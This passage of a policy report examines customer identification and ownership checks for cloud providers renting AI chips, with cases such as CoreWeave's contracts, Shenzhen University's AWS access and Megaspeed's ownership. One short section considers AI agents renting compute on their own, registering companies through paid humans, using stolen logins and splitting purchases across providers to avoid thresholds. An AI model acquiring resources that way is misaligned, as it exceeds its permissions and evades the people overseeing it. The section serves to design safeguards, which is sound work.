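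OpenAI's purchases from CoreWeave are better documented. CoreWeave (2025) announced the first contract in March 2025, worth up to $11.9 billion, for training models and delivering them to users. The companies agreed to up to $4 billion more in May and up to $6.5 billion more in September, for a total of about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave (2025) said the September expansion would power the training of OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models". A regulator could have learned the customer, the provider, the approximate spending and the purpose from press releases alone.

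The contract is vaguer than the press releases about what the computing is for. It limits OpenAI to using the service for the business operations of OpenAI and its affiliates, subject to CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. OpenAI could spend a year running existing models instead of training new ones without breaching that clause, although doing so would contradict the announcement.

Anthropic disclosed less about its own April 2026 deal with CoreWeave. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026), the capacity would help Anthropic build and run its Claude models on several kinds of Nvidia chips in American data centers. CoreWeave's chief executive called the deal a "multibillion-dollar contract", but the companies declined to give exact terms.

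OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when they signed these contracts. The public learned of them largely because CoreWeave is listed and must inform its shareholders. Disclosure therefore depends on how important the contract is to the seller, and a very large customer can still be too unimportant to the seller to be named. Fortune (2025) reported from CoreWeave's stock market listing documents that Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's $1.92 billion revenue in 2024 and an unnamed company another 15%. The unnamed company's share was $288 million, enough to rent about 16,000 chips all year at $2 per chip-hour.

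US accounting rules require a company to disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. In CoreWeave's accounts for 2025, as summarised by Bakshi Finance, Microsoft's share of revenue rose to 67%, and the customer that had provided 15% fell below 10%. A hyperscaler has far higher revenue, so a $288 million customer would fall well below the 10% threshold there.

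Some providers also own stakes in their customers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. A major investor can usually see financial statements and find out who the other large shareholders are, so it may know more about the customer's ownership than any sales contract would reveal. It also has a financial interest in the customer's success, which makes it a less independent checker. In CoreWeave's case, the customer owns stock in the provider. OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave stock under their March 2025 deal, which gives CoreWeave no information about who owns OpenAI.

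### Would enhanced checks only repeat what providers know?

With so much on file already, a provider could reasonably object that enhanced due diligence would be redundant. The objection rests on three premises:

1. Providers have already identified their large customers.
2. The information they hold is accurate.
3. Regulators can obtain it when they need it.

If all three are true, further checks will mostly produce paperwork.

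The first premise is clearly true of Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, in that CoreWeave knows which company it is dealing with. It is less certain for the people behind a company or the user behind a reseller. Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that ordinary billing shows how much computing each customer uses, but they recommended a know-your-customer scheme to establish who the end user is.

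Not every customer goes through a long negotiation. A customer can accept CoreWeave's *Spot Terms of Service*, which cover computing sold on the spot market, by clicking a button or simply starting to use the service. CoreWeave may insist on talking to a new customer before renting it thousands of chips this way, but the terms do not require it. A customer could also rent 2,000 chips from each of five providers, and none of them would know that the total was 10,000.

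The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Providers have a strong interest in measuring chips and hours correctly because they charge for them, and customers have little chance to alter the meter. Providers also need the customer's accurate legal name in case they have to sue. They have much less commercial reason to find out whether a foreign fund owns 30% of the customer, or whether a cluster that the customer said was for drug discovery is training a chatbot, because neither changes the bill.

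Promises in the contract help a little, because CoreWeave could bring a claim for breach if a customer lied about its identity. But CoreWeave would first have to discover the lie, and it might not look very hard while the customer is paying on time. A law against the same lie would give someone other than CoreWeave a reason to look.

The third premise, that regulators can get the information when they need it, is true if they already know whom to ask about. Both CoreWeave agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. Under the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave must try to warn OpenAI in advance so that OpenAI can contest the demand, and it should disclose only what its lawyers believe the law requires. This may slow an investigation, but a regulator with a valid order should eventually get the records.

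A regulator that has never heard of the start-up in Texas has no reason to seek an order. CoreWeave could not volunteer the information if its contract with the start-up resembled the one with OpenAI, under which even the existence of the agreement is confidential. A legal duty to report would let the provider pass on what it already had, because the confidentiality terms make an exception for disclosures required by law.

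CoreWeave's privacy policy also sets no minimum retention period like the five years that apply to US banks. The company keeps personal data for as long as it has a business need or legal obligation to do so, then deletes, anonymises or isolates it. A regulator who learned of a dangerous model three years after the contract ended might therefore be unable to find out who had rented the chips.

Even if all three premises were true, enhanced checks could still be useful if nobody had put the information together. The salesperson may have heard that the start-up models proteins, the finance team may know that most of its money comes from one overseas investor, and a support engineer may have seen from its messages that it is training a language model. None of these facts is alarming alone, but someone responsible for reviewing the customer as a whole would at least ask why a company that says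 it models proteins is training a language model.

### Three customers with 10,000 chips each

The argument that enhanced due diligence would be redundant is most persuasive for a listed company that rents from a hyperscaler. Suppose a large American drug company has bought ordinary cloud services from the same provider for ten years and now rents 10,000 AI chips. It publishes audited accounts, and US securities law requires most shareholders with more than 5% to disclose their holdings. The provider has a decade of paid invoices and probably knows many of the company's technical staff. Asking the company to prove that it exists, or to name its main owners, would add almost nothing to what the provider could find in an afternoon. The provider would know less about how the company uses the chips, because neither its accounts nor its payment history shows what it is training.

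A new private company at a specialist GPU cloud has a much shorter record. It may have no public accounts, and its largest shareholders may be investment funds whose own investors are unknown. Poolside, a French AI start-up, is broadly this kind of customer. Fortune named it alongside Meta and OpenAI as a source of CoreWeave's growing backlog. Specialist clouds have reason to examine such companies' finances closely. CoreWeave warned its investors, in a filing quoted on the wiki *Primary documents*, that early-stage and private customers may carry a greater risk of insolvency.

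A credit check does not necessarily identify a customer's owners. If a well-known venture fund holds 20% of a start-up and a company registered in the British Virgin Islands holds 60%, a credit analyst may be satisfied once the start-up has the money in the bank. Someone checking for export-control risk would want to know who owns the British Virgin Islands company. A smaller provider may also have few compliance staff and depend on two or three customers for most of its income, so it may be reluctant to press them for an answer.

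The third customer rents its 10,000 chips through a reseller. The provider's contract, payments, support messages and meter readings may all point to the reseller, so a regulator who served the provider with an order might learn only the reseller's name. If the reseller has already checked its client, a duty to pass on the results would give the provider new information with little extra work. If it hasn't, someone would have to identify the client from scratch.

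## Verifying who the customer is

A provider that asks "who is the customer?" could be asking three different things.

A procurement manager might sign a contract for 10,000 chips on behalf of a Singapore company, which then rents them to a laboratory in Seoul. The provider may want to know whether the Singapore company exists, whether the manager has the authority to commit it to $175 million, and who will run software on the chips. An official company register can show whether the company exists, and a board resolution or a call to a director can confirm whether the manager may sign, but none of these checks would reveal that the laboratory will use the chips.

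A provider has verified a customer's identity when it has compared the customer's claims about itself with evidence from another source and has good reason to believe they match. The provider already has commercial reasons to check the Singapore company and the manager, because it may have to sue over unpaid bills, and the company could refuse to honour a contract that the manager had no power to sign. It has no similar reason to look for the hidden laboratory, which costs it nothing as long as the company pays.

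### The identification programme in the 2024 proposal

The 2024 proposed IaaS rule contains the most detailed identity checks US officials have drafted for cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security would require each US provider to write and follow a customer identification programme, a term it took from banking. The proposal defines the customer as whoever contracts with the provider for the account, so the basic checks apply to the Singapore company, not the laboratory.

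Before opening an account for a foreign company, the provider would have to obtain:

- its business name and any other names it trades under
- its principal place of business, the jurisdiction whose law it is organised under, and the places from which it will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners, who would go through the same checks
- its means and source of payment, such as a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet
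- an email address and telephone number.

Once the account is running, the provider would also record the IP addresses the customer connects from, with the date and time of each connection.

The provider would first have to work out whether the applicant and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they all are, the other identity duties do not apply. The provider could not just take the applicant's word, because the proposal requires reasonable due diligence on anyone who claims to be a US person. The American start-up in Texas would therefore face little more than a check on whether it is American.

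For foreign customers, the provider could rely on documents, other methods, or both. If it uses documents, its written programme must list the ones it accepts and explain how staff will tell whether they are valid. If it uses other methods, such as searching a foreign company register, the programme must describe them. The provider must form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is, the same standard banks must meet.

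The provider would gather more information about the people who sign for a company only if its ordinary checks failed or left it doubting who the company was. It would use this information to confirm the company's identity. The proposal does not separately require proof that the signatory has authority to bind the company.

The programme must also cover failed checks, much as a bank's procedures do, including what a customer may do with an account while a check is unresolved. It must give genuine customers a way to seek redress if they fail a check or a thief has used their details.

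The period before verification is complete matters more for large customers. The draft text calls for verification before an account is opened, but it also lets providers set terms for using an account while verification continues. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow this early access. A hobbyist could do little with ten days on a small server, but ten days on 10,000 H100s is 2.4 million chip-hours, enough for roughly ten times the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A rule for high-compute customers would need to require verification before they can use the chips.

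Providers would keep the identifying details, the results of each check and an explanation of any discrepancy for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Banks keep identifying details for five years. The bureau estimated that identifying a customer, verifying its identity and keeping the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average. That may be about right for a small server account, but it is very little for a $175 million customer.

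### A list better suited to companies

Payment details and internet addresses help investigators trace a hacker who has rented a server for a week. Egan and Heim were thinking of companies that train very large models, and the identity checks they suggested look more like those a bank runs on a corporate client.

| What the provider wants to know | 2024 proposed IaaS rule | Egan and Heim (2023) |
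|---|---|---|
| Which entity is signing | Names, address, jurisdiction | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, unique identifier such as a tax number |
| Whether the signatory may bind it | More details on signatories, only if ordinary checks fail | Directors, senior managers, board members, governing documents |
| Who uses the account | Places of use and internet addresses; foreign resellers identify their own customers | Details of anyone subletting the compute, "where relevant" |

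With the governing documents and a list of directors, a provider could check whether the person who signed the contract was authorized to do so. Egan and Heim also propose that providers check the details against domestic and foreign government registries. They expect companies to have most of this information ready, since their banks already ask for it.

The unique identifier is useful because company names are ambiguous. It would also help a provider notice when accounts with different trading names belong to one company, which Egan and Heim wanted providers to watch for. The 2024 proposal has no such field. The bureau left out national identification numbers after public comments convinced it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

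Egan and Heim's list includes detailed questions for the company that signs the contract, but its only mention of the actual user is a single phrase about subletting.

### What resellers would have to do

The 2024 proposal goes further. American resellers would need their own identification programmes, although they could adopt their supplier's. American providers could deal only with foreign resellers that follow a written programme meeting the same standards. The provider would have to certify those programmes to Commerce every year and hand over a copy within ten days of a request. If it learned that a reseller was ignoring its programme, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

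The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the government would have no direct way to enforce these duties against the foreign reseller. It would have to act through the provider, which could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $175 million contract, the maximum would be $350 million.

Even a reseller that complied fully would not normally disclose its clients' names. It would give the provider a description of its checks, along with figures such as how many of its foreign customers remained unverified. If the Singapore company were an honest reseller, the provider and Commerce would know how it identifies clients but would have to ask it who they are. Only the separate report on large training runs would name the client.

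Verification is even harder with longer resale chains. The bureau's introduction describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider. If the Singapore company sold capacity to a second reseller in Jakarta, which then sold it to the laboratory, the Jakarta company might not fit that description. The Singapore company would have to identify the Jakarta company, but perhaps nobody would have to identify the laboratory.

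To be exempt from these checks under the proposal, a provider would need the Commerce Secretary to approve its programme for deterring abuse. Under the programme, the provider would list warning signs of hacking, detect them and respond, for example by closing an account or notifying the police. Senior management would have to approve the programme, and Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared threat data with other companies.

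This exemption makes some sense for hackers, whose activity on a server may expose them, but much less for high-compute customers. A company secretly training a model for a foreign army does not attack anyone from its rented chips, so a system designed to detect attacks would probably miss it. The proposal partly addresses this by still requiring exempt providers to report foreign customers' large training runs, including the customer's name, address and payment details.

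### Shenzhen University

The Reuters article *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, August 2024) reported on more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases. At least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. One of them, Shenzhen University, had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account that gave access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which the United States bans from export to China. The tender did not specify the project.

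The university got the account through an intermediary that the journalists called Yunda Technology Ltd Co. All four entities that named AWS in their documents had gone through Chinese intermediaries. The purchase was legal because US rules did not then treat cloud access as an export. AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws.

Whether an identity check would have exposed the university depends on whose name was on the account, and the reported facts fit two arrangements. Yunda may have set up the account in Shenzhen University's name, in which case a provider that verified the account holder's legal name would have found the university. Or Yunda may have held the account itself and passed on the login. With the same check, the provider would then have found a real Chinese company, and proof that Yunda's employee had authority to sign would not have revealed the university. To find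 it, the provider would have had to ask who was going to use the account and check the answer.

Even identifying Yunda takes some care. Taipei Times (2024) printed the company's Chinese name, which translates as Chengdu Yunda Technology. One of China's largest courier companies is also called Yunda in English, though its Chinese name begins with a different character. A registration number would confirm which company is meant.

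It is also unclear how much of this Amazon already knew. Two former executives told Baptista and colleagues that Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients. Reuters' companion list of the purchases includes a vocational college in Fujian whose tender described an AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s. AWS replied that most of that small contract was for skills training and that the cloud portion had used no restricted chips. A tender therefore shows what a buyer ordered, but not necessarily what it used. The reply also suggests that AWS could look up the account once someone had identified it.

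*Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, uses the Shenzhen case to argue for a know-your-customer law. It accepts that providers probably collect some information about large customers but calls this "informal awareness", and notes that the case came to light only because journalists searched procurement documents. This is a good argument for giving the government more information, but a weaker one for checking the contracting party, because if Yunda held the account, a law that required checking only Yunda would have left the university hidden.

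The purchase would also have been too small to trigger enhanced due diligence on the largest customers. At $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours, or eight chips for about ten weeks.

A less famous entry in the Reuters list is closer to the top tier. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992:

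500 × 8 × 4,992 ≈ 20 million

That is well above the 12 million in the November 2026 remote access rule. A company in Hefei won the contract, and Reuters could not find out which cloud provider, if any, was involved. Two months after the institute's tender, the US government added the university to its list of restricted buyers.

US export rules now extend beyond the contracting party to some extent. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required companies seeking case-by-case review of certain chip exports to China to list remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule covers computing that a data center provides "to or for" companies based in the listed countries. "For" seems to include a company that buys through an intermediary like Yunda. The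 rule still applies only if the supplier knows, or has strong reason to suspect, that the company is based in one of those countries.

### A listed company

Verification adds least when the customer is a large listed company, like the drug company that rents from a hyperscaler. The check may show which subsidiary is signing, which matters if the parent has not guaranteed the debt. But for a contract this large, the provider's lawyers would normally find that out and ask for proof of the signatory's authority even if no law required it.

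The users may still be unknown, as they are for the chips Microsoft rents from Nebius. A famous customer could even make this problem worse if the provider took the name as a reason to ask nothing further.

### An account operated by an AI agent

Egan and Heim call for a legal entity behind every customer, partly as a defence against AI agents that rent computing power for themselves. Such an agent could fill in a sign-up form and pay with a card or cryptocurrency, but it could not truthfully name a person or company that had agreed to the contract. A provider that verified the name before opening the account would stop an agent that invented one.

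An agent with human help is harder to stop. It could pay somebody to register a company, and the company register would then contain a genuine entry. Checking the directors' identity documents, as Egan and Heim suggest, would at least lead the provider to a person it could question. If the agent instead stole an existing customer's login, the provider would be serving the agent even though it had verified the customer correctly.

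A company may legitimately let a software agent buy computing power as needed, and US law generally allows software to make contracts that bind whoever it acts for. But if an agent with permission to rent 50 chips orders 5,000, the provider cannot tell from the company's registration whether anyone approved the order. The provider could ask customers to name the people who may approve orders above a certain size, and confirm large orders with them directly.

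A compute threshold is poorly suited to this danger. Many capable models can each run on a single eight-chip server, which would cost $16 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. An agent could rent hundreds of these servers from different providers without becoming a high-compute customer of any of them. The 2024 proposal has no minimum size, so it would be more likely to catch the agent's first purchase than a scheme that checks only the largest renters.

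### The signatory or the users behind it

For most high-compute customers that sign directly, verification would mean checking a name the provider already has. It would rarely give the provider a new fact, but it is cheap and worth doing once. It would matter most for a young private company or a foreign one with few public records.

A reseller's users may be unknown to both the provider and the regulator. The provider has little commercial reason to find out who they are, so a legal duty to identify them would change what it does.

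A duty to name the people who use a customer's computing power would need a limit, or OpenAI might have to name everyone who uses ChatGPT. The duty could sensibly stop at whoever chooses what software the chips run. The contracting party could state whether anyone else will run their own software on the chips, and name each such user above a certain size. Someone would then have to verify those names as carefully as the name on the contract, since a dishonest reseller could supply a false name.

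Honest resellers may object that the provider could use their client lists to win those clients directly. They could send the names to the regulator instead, but then the provider, which is the one able to switch off the chips, would not know who was using them.

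## Finding out who owns and controls the customer

A Singapore company can pass every identity check and still take orders from someone in Shenzhen. To discover this, a provider has to find out who owns the company, who owns those owners, and who else can tell the company what to do.

Rules on ownership use four concepts, which often give different answers for the same customer. Beneficial owners are the individuals who ultimately own or control the customer. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. A company's headquarters is the place its managers run it from, which may be far from its registered address. Control is the power to decide what the company does. It usually comes with shares, but a contract, a large loan or a right to appoint directors can also give someone control.

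### A 24% stake that may carry control

Suppose Ms Lin, who lives in Shenzhen, holds 60% of a holding company based there. The holding company holds 40% of a Singapore start-up that wants to rent 10,000 chips. Twelve unrelated investors hold 5% each. The usual way to work out Lin's indirect stake is to multiply along the chain:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 25% stake, multiplying along the chain | Lin has 24% and does not count as an owner |
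| 25% stake, counting majority-held companies in full | Lin has 40% and counts as an owner |
| 50% stake | Lin falls short by either method |
| Control | Probably Lin, depending on voting and side agreements |
| Ultimate parent | The holding company, if 40% makes it a parent |

The 25% test is sensitive to small changes. If the holding company bought another 2% of the start-up, Lin's stake would rise to 25.2% and the start-up would have to name her, though her power over it would hardly have changed. British law avoids this problem by crediting a person with the whole stake held by any company in which they have a majority.

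The US Treasury's sanctions office counts ownership in a similar way, but it treats a company as blocked if people on its blocking list together own 50% or more of it. If Lin were on the list, the holding company would be blocked but the start-up would not.

Control depends on facts that the percentages leave out. Lin can outvote everyone else at the holding company, so she decides how it votes at the start-up. The twelve small investors there can outvote it only if at least nine act together, since eight would tie. If five miss the meeting, Lin wins. An agreement among the shareholders might let her appoint most of the directors, or it might let the small investors appoint them and leave her with little say.

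A bank-style check could miss someone who controls the customer but owns less than 25% of it. A US bank has to identify only the owners of 25% or more and one person with significant responsibility for managing the company, such as the chief executive. The 2024 proposed IaaS rule defines beneficial owners more broadly, to include anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer.

Lin cannot be the ultimate parent, because she is not a company. The holding company can be, but only if it counts as the start-up's parent. Accounting rules generally define a parent by control, and a 40% stake may be enough for control when the other shares are spread among many owners. If it isn't enough, the start-up has no parent, and only its own headquarters in Singapore matters.

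### Headquarters and ultimate parents in US export rules

Since November 2023, exporters of advanced AI chips have needed a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The AI Diffusion Rule folded that requirement into a worldwide one in January 2025, and four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new rule. When exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed, BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it still applied. A company selling chips to the Singapore start-up therefore has to find out where the start-up's ultimate parent is.

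BIS added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using or servicing their chips. It did not define the term. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the relief could cover several kinds of business, and advises operators to keep checking their obligations as they take on clients or add capacity.

Baker McKenzie also says it has been unclear since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. The 2023 requirement refers to an entity "whose ultimate parent company" is in a listed country, which suggests only one. The May guidance refers at one point to entities that have "ultimate parent companies" there, which could mean several parents for one entity or one parent for each entity. BIS's introduction to the November 2026 remote access rule uses the singular again, but this does not exclude a second parent.

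Whether a company can have two ultimate parents matters most for joint ventures. Suppose a California company and a Shenzhen company each own half of a cloud business in Malaysia. If the business can have two ultimate parents, one of them is Chinese and exporters need a licence to supply it. If it can have only one, somebody has to decide which owner counts, or whether the business has no ultimate parent. With two ultimate parents, the business might also qualify through its American parent for the exemption from the November rule's licence requirement for Malaysia, but still need a licence because of its Chinese parent.

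The due diligence that the Bureau of Industry and Security expects under the November rule is broader than the licence test because it extends to "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. That phrase sets no 25% minimum, so it covers Lin's 24% stake and also a 2% stake held by a Shanghai fund, which would be too small to make the fund a parent company. Read literally, it covers a stake held by an American living in Beijing but not one held by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore.

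These extra facts can still give a company the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. A data center that learned of Lin's stake but never asked who appoints the start-up's directors would have trouble claiming later that it suspected nothing. The phrase leaves open how many layers of ownership a data center must trace and what it should do if an investor refuses to answer.

### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

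In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai-based AI start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought the servers for about $100 million from Aivres, a US-based server maker. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export rules. The arrangement appeared to be legal at the time, according to the Journal.

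INF Tech's headquarters were in Shanghai, and that was enough to identify it as a Chinese company without tracing its shareholders. The export rules would treat it the same way even if Americans held every share.

The seller's ownership was a harder question. Inspur, a Chinese server group, owned about a third of Aivres and was on the US Entity List, which names companies that cannot receive US technology without a licence. A one-third stake exceeds a 25% ownership threshold but not a 50% one. In September 2025 BIS adopted a 50% rule for companies owned by firms on the list, then suspended it until November 2026. Inspur's stake alone would not have brought Aivres under that rule, even if it had been in force.

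At about 36,000 TPP each, the data center's 2,300 Blackwell chips total some 83 million TPP, roughly seven times the licence threshold in the remote access rule. If Indosat was still serving INF Tech when the rule took effect, it has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### Megaspeed's owners on paper and in practice

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. It is a cloud provider, but chip sellers and data center landlords had to decide whether to accept it as a customer, and anyone renting it computing power would have faced the same problem with its ownership.

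Public filings clearly identify Megaspeed's owner and director. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, traced the later changes through Singapore's company register. The company passed to Huang Le Limited when it changed its name. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, was a director until November 2023, when Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, became the sole shareholder. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed.

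Thairath Online reports that Tan owns Swiftdata. If so, a 25% test in 2024 would have identified Tan, and an ultimate-parent test would have identified Swiftdata. Neither result would have suggested a Chinese owner.

Two governments identify a different person, Alice Huang, as in charge of Megaspeed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), said police had investigated her as the company's "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers". That investigation began in February 2025, more than a year after her directorship ended. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) also called her the chief executive when describing an interview in June 2025. Megaspeed says she officially left on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases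 details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

The police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence over the suspected false declarations about servers that they were investigating.

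Huang is a Hong Kong resident, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. But knowing her role would not have settled Megaspeed's status under those rules, because a person cannot be an ultimate parent. A provider would still have had to ask where Megaspeed's managers actually worked. Senator Cotton's office (2025), relying on press reports, told the Commerce Secretary in a letter that most of the executives were based in China. If that was correct, there was a case for treating the company as headquartered there.

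Megaspeed's accounts show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and Liang found that its liabilities had grown to almost the same amount. The auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion. Someone had evidently supplied Megaspeed with a great deal of money or equipment on credit, and a creditor that large may have influence over the company without owning shares in it.

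Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found in Malaysian records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The agreement, which dates from June 2024 and was still active on 11 November 2026, gave Apex a claim on the assets if the subsidiary failed to meet certain obligations. Because a pledge is not a shareholding, a list of owners would not have included it, but a lender checking for rival claims on the equipment might well have found it.

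Other claims about Alibaba are less certain. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have financed billions of dollars of Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The pledge is consistent with that allegation but does not establish the amount. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, who track data centers for the research firm SemiAnalysis, call Alibaba Megaspeed's primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, but they had not been able to use the company's service. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

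The claim that Megaspeed's chips reached China is also unproven. Thairath Online, citing customs data, puts Megaspeed's imports at about 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion. Bloomberg reported that this was tens of thousands more than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The gap could mean that chips were diverted, or that some were in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit.

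The US investigation began in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place. Bot Mutiny also found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

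Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Singapore's prime minister said on 24 November that his country would continue its own investigation (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

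### Checking owners against a register

A provider would normally ask the customer for a chart of its owners and check each link against an official register. How well this works depends on the country.

Singapore's public register lists shareholders and directors. Companies there must also file the names of their controllers, but only government agencies can see that list. A provider checking Megaspeed could therefore have confirmed that Swiftdata held the shares without finding out who controlled Swiftdata.

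It could have learned something by visiting Swiftdata's registered address. When Liang went there in November 2026, an interior design firm had occupied the unit for more than four years, and the firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata. A year earlier, Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, had looked for another of Tan's companies and found a co-working space with no record of it. An odd address is weak evidence on its own (OpenAI used a private mailbox address when it signed with CoreWeave), but it is a good reason to ask a little-known company for more information.

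Britain publishes more about control. Companies House's *Company Overview for DARKHORSE CLOUD LIMITED (14698830)*, for example, records that someone holds at least 75% of the votes and can appoint or remove directors. Since November 2025, Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors and the people named as controllers. These checks help to establish that the named person exists, but they can't rule out that someone else is giving that person instructions.

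Indonesia's beneficial ownership register uses a 25% threshold for shares and voting rights. The extract in Tax Policy Associates' *PT ICS Remedy Indonesia beneficial ownership* (2026) carries a warning that the data are "self reported" and that companies are responsible for their accuracy. If a customer gives the same false name to the register and to its provider, comparing the two will falsely reassure the provider.

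In the United States, Congress created a national register of beneficial owners in 2021, and FinCEN began collecting names in January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they do not have to name American owners. FinCEN appears to have kept the exemption through 2026. A Delaware company's formation papers do not have to name its shareholders, so there may be no official record of who owns the start-up in Texas.

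The change hurt investigators more than cloud providers, who never had access. Congress had reserved the register for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, for banks and similar institutions. A law requiring cloud providers to verify owners would be much more useful if it also let them consult such a register, and if the register covered domestic companies again.

European ownership registers used to be open to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to open the registers to people with a "legitimate interest", including a business that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. A cloud provider worried about export controls might not fit that description. Banks have access as part of their anti-money-laundering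 duties, which cloud providers do not share.

When registers don't show who owns or controls the customer, the provider has to rely on the customer's own documents. The useful ones are the shareholder register, the articles of association, any agreement on voting or board seats, and the main loan contracts. A journalist cannot demand these, but a provider can refuse access to 10,000 chips until it has them. In Lin's case, the shareholder agreement would probably show whether she controlled the start-up, although no set of documents can rule out a secret agreement.

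Even police have trouble with ownership chains and shipments that cross borders. Singapore's investigators needed records from abroad to check what companies had declared about their servers, and the Ministry of Home Affairs said the American supplier Supermicro had given them only limited cooperation. A compliance officer at a small GPU cloud would have less time and no legal powers.

### Funds and governments as owners

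Many AI start-ups belong largely to investment funds, which separate money from control. Investors supply the money, while the fund's managers decide how to vote the shares. Suppose a fund holds 30% of a customer and a foreign government's pension scheme supplied 90% of the fund's money:

0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, or 27%

The pension scheme meets the 25% test though it may have no vote, while Lin, who may run the company, falls short with 24%. A provider would do better to ask who manages the fund and whether any investor has special rights over the start-up or receives its technical information. The managers may have promised their investors confidentiality, so the provider might have to accept a statement that no investor from a listed country holds such rights.

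Governments don't fit the definition of a beneficial owner well, because no individual owns a state. A customer required to name a person might name a minister or the head of a state investment company, but the provider would learn more from the name of the country. A state can also gain influence through a very small stake. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. An ownership threshold of 25%, or even 5%, would miss that stake.

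The possible harm also depends on what the investor wants. A Gulf state's fund seeking a financial return poses a different risk from a military research institute seeking a model, although both are foreign and state-owned. The provider can spot either investor on an ownership chart but cannot learn from the chart what that investor wants.

### Listed companies and opaque ones

Most of this work would be wasted on a large listed company, because its main shareholders are already publicly disclosed. US banks do not have to identify the beneficial owners of companies listed on the main American stock exchanges, and cloud providers could reasonably have the same exemption.

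Alibaba is listed too, and no shareholder would meet a 25% ownership test. Its public filings disclose that a group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, can nominate most of its directors. The location of its headquarters, Hangzhou, is also public, and is the only fact needed to apply the export rules. An exemption for listed companies should therefore waive the search for shareholders, but not the check on where the company and its parent are headquartered.

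The duty would yield new facts when the customer is a private company with an offshore shareholder, such as who is behind a 60% stake registered in the British Virgin Islands. A customer with something to hide has good reason not to volunteer such facts. Most start-ups could answer quickly, because their lawyers keep a list of shareholders for fundraising. The provider would also learn something if a start-up couldn't or wouldn't produce that list.

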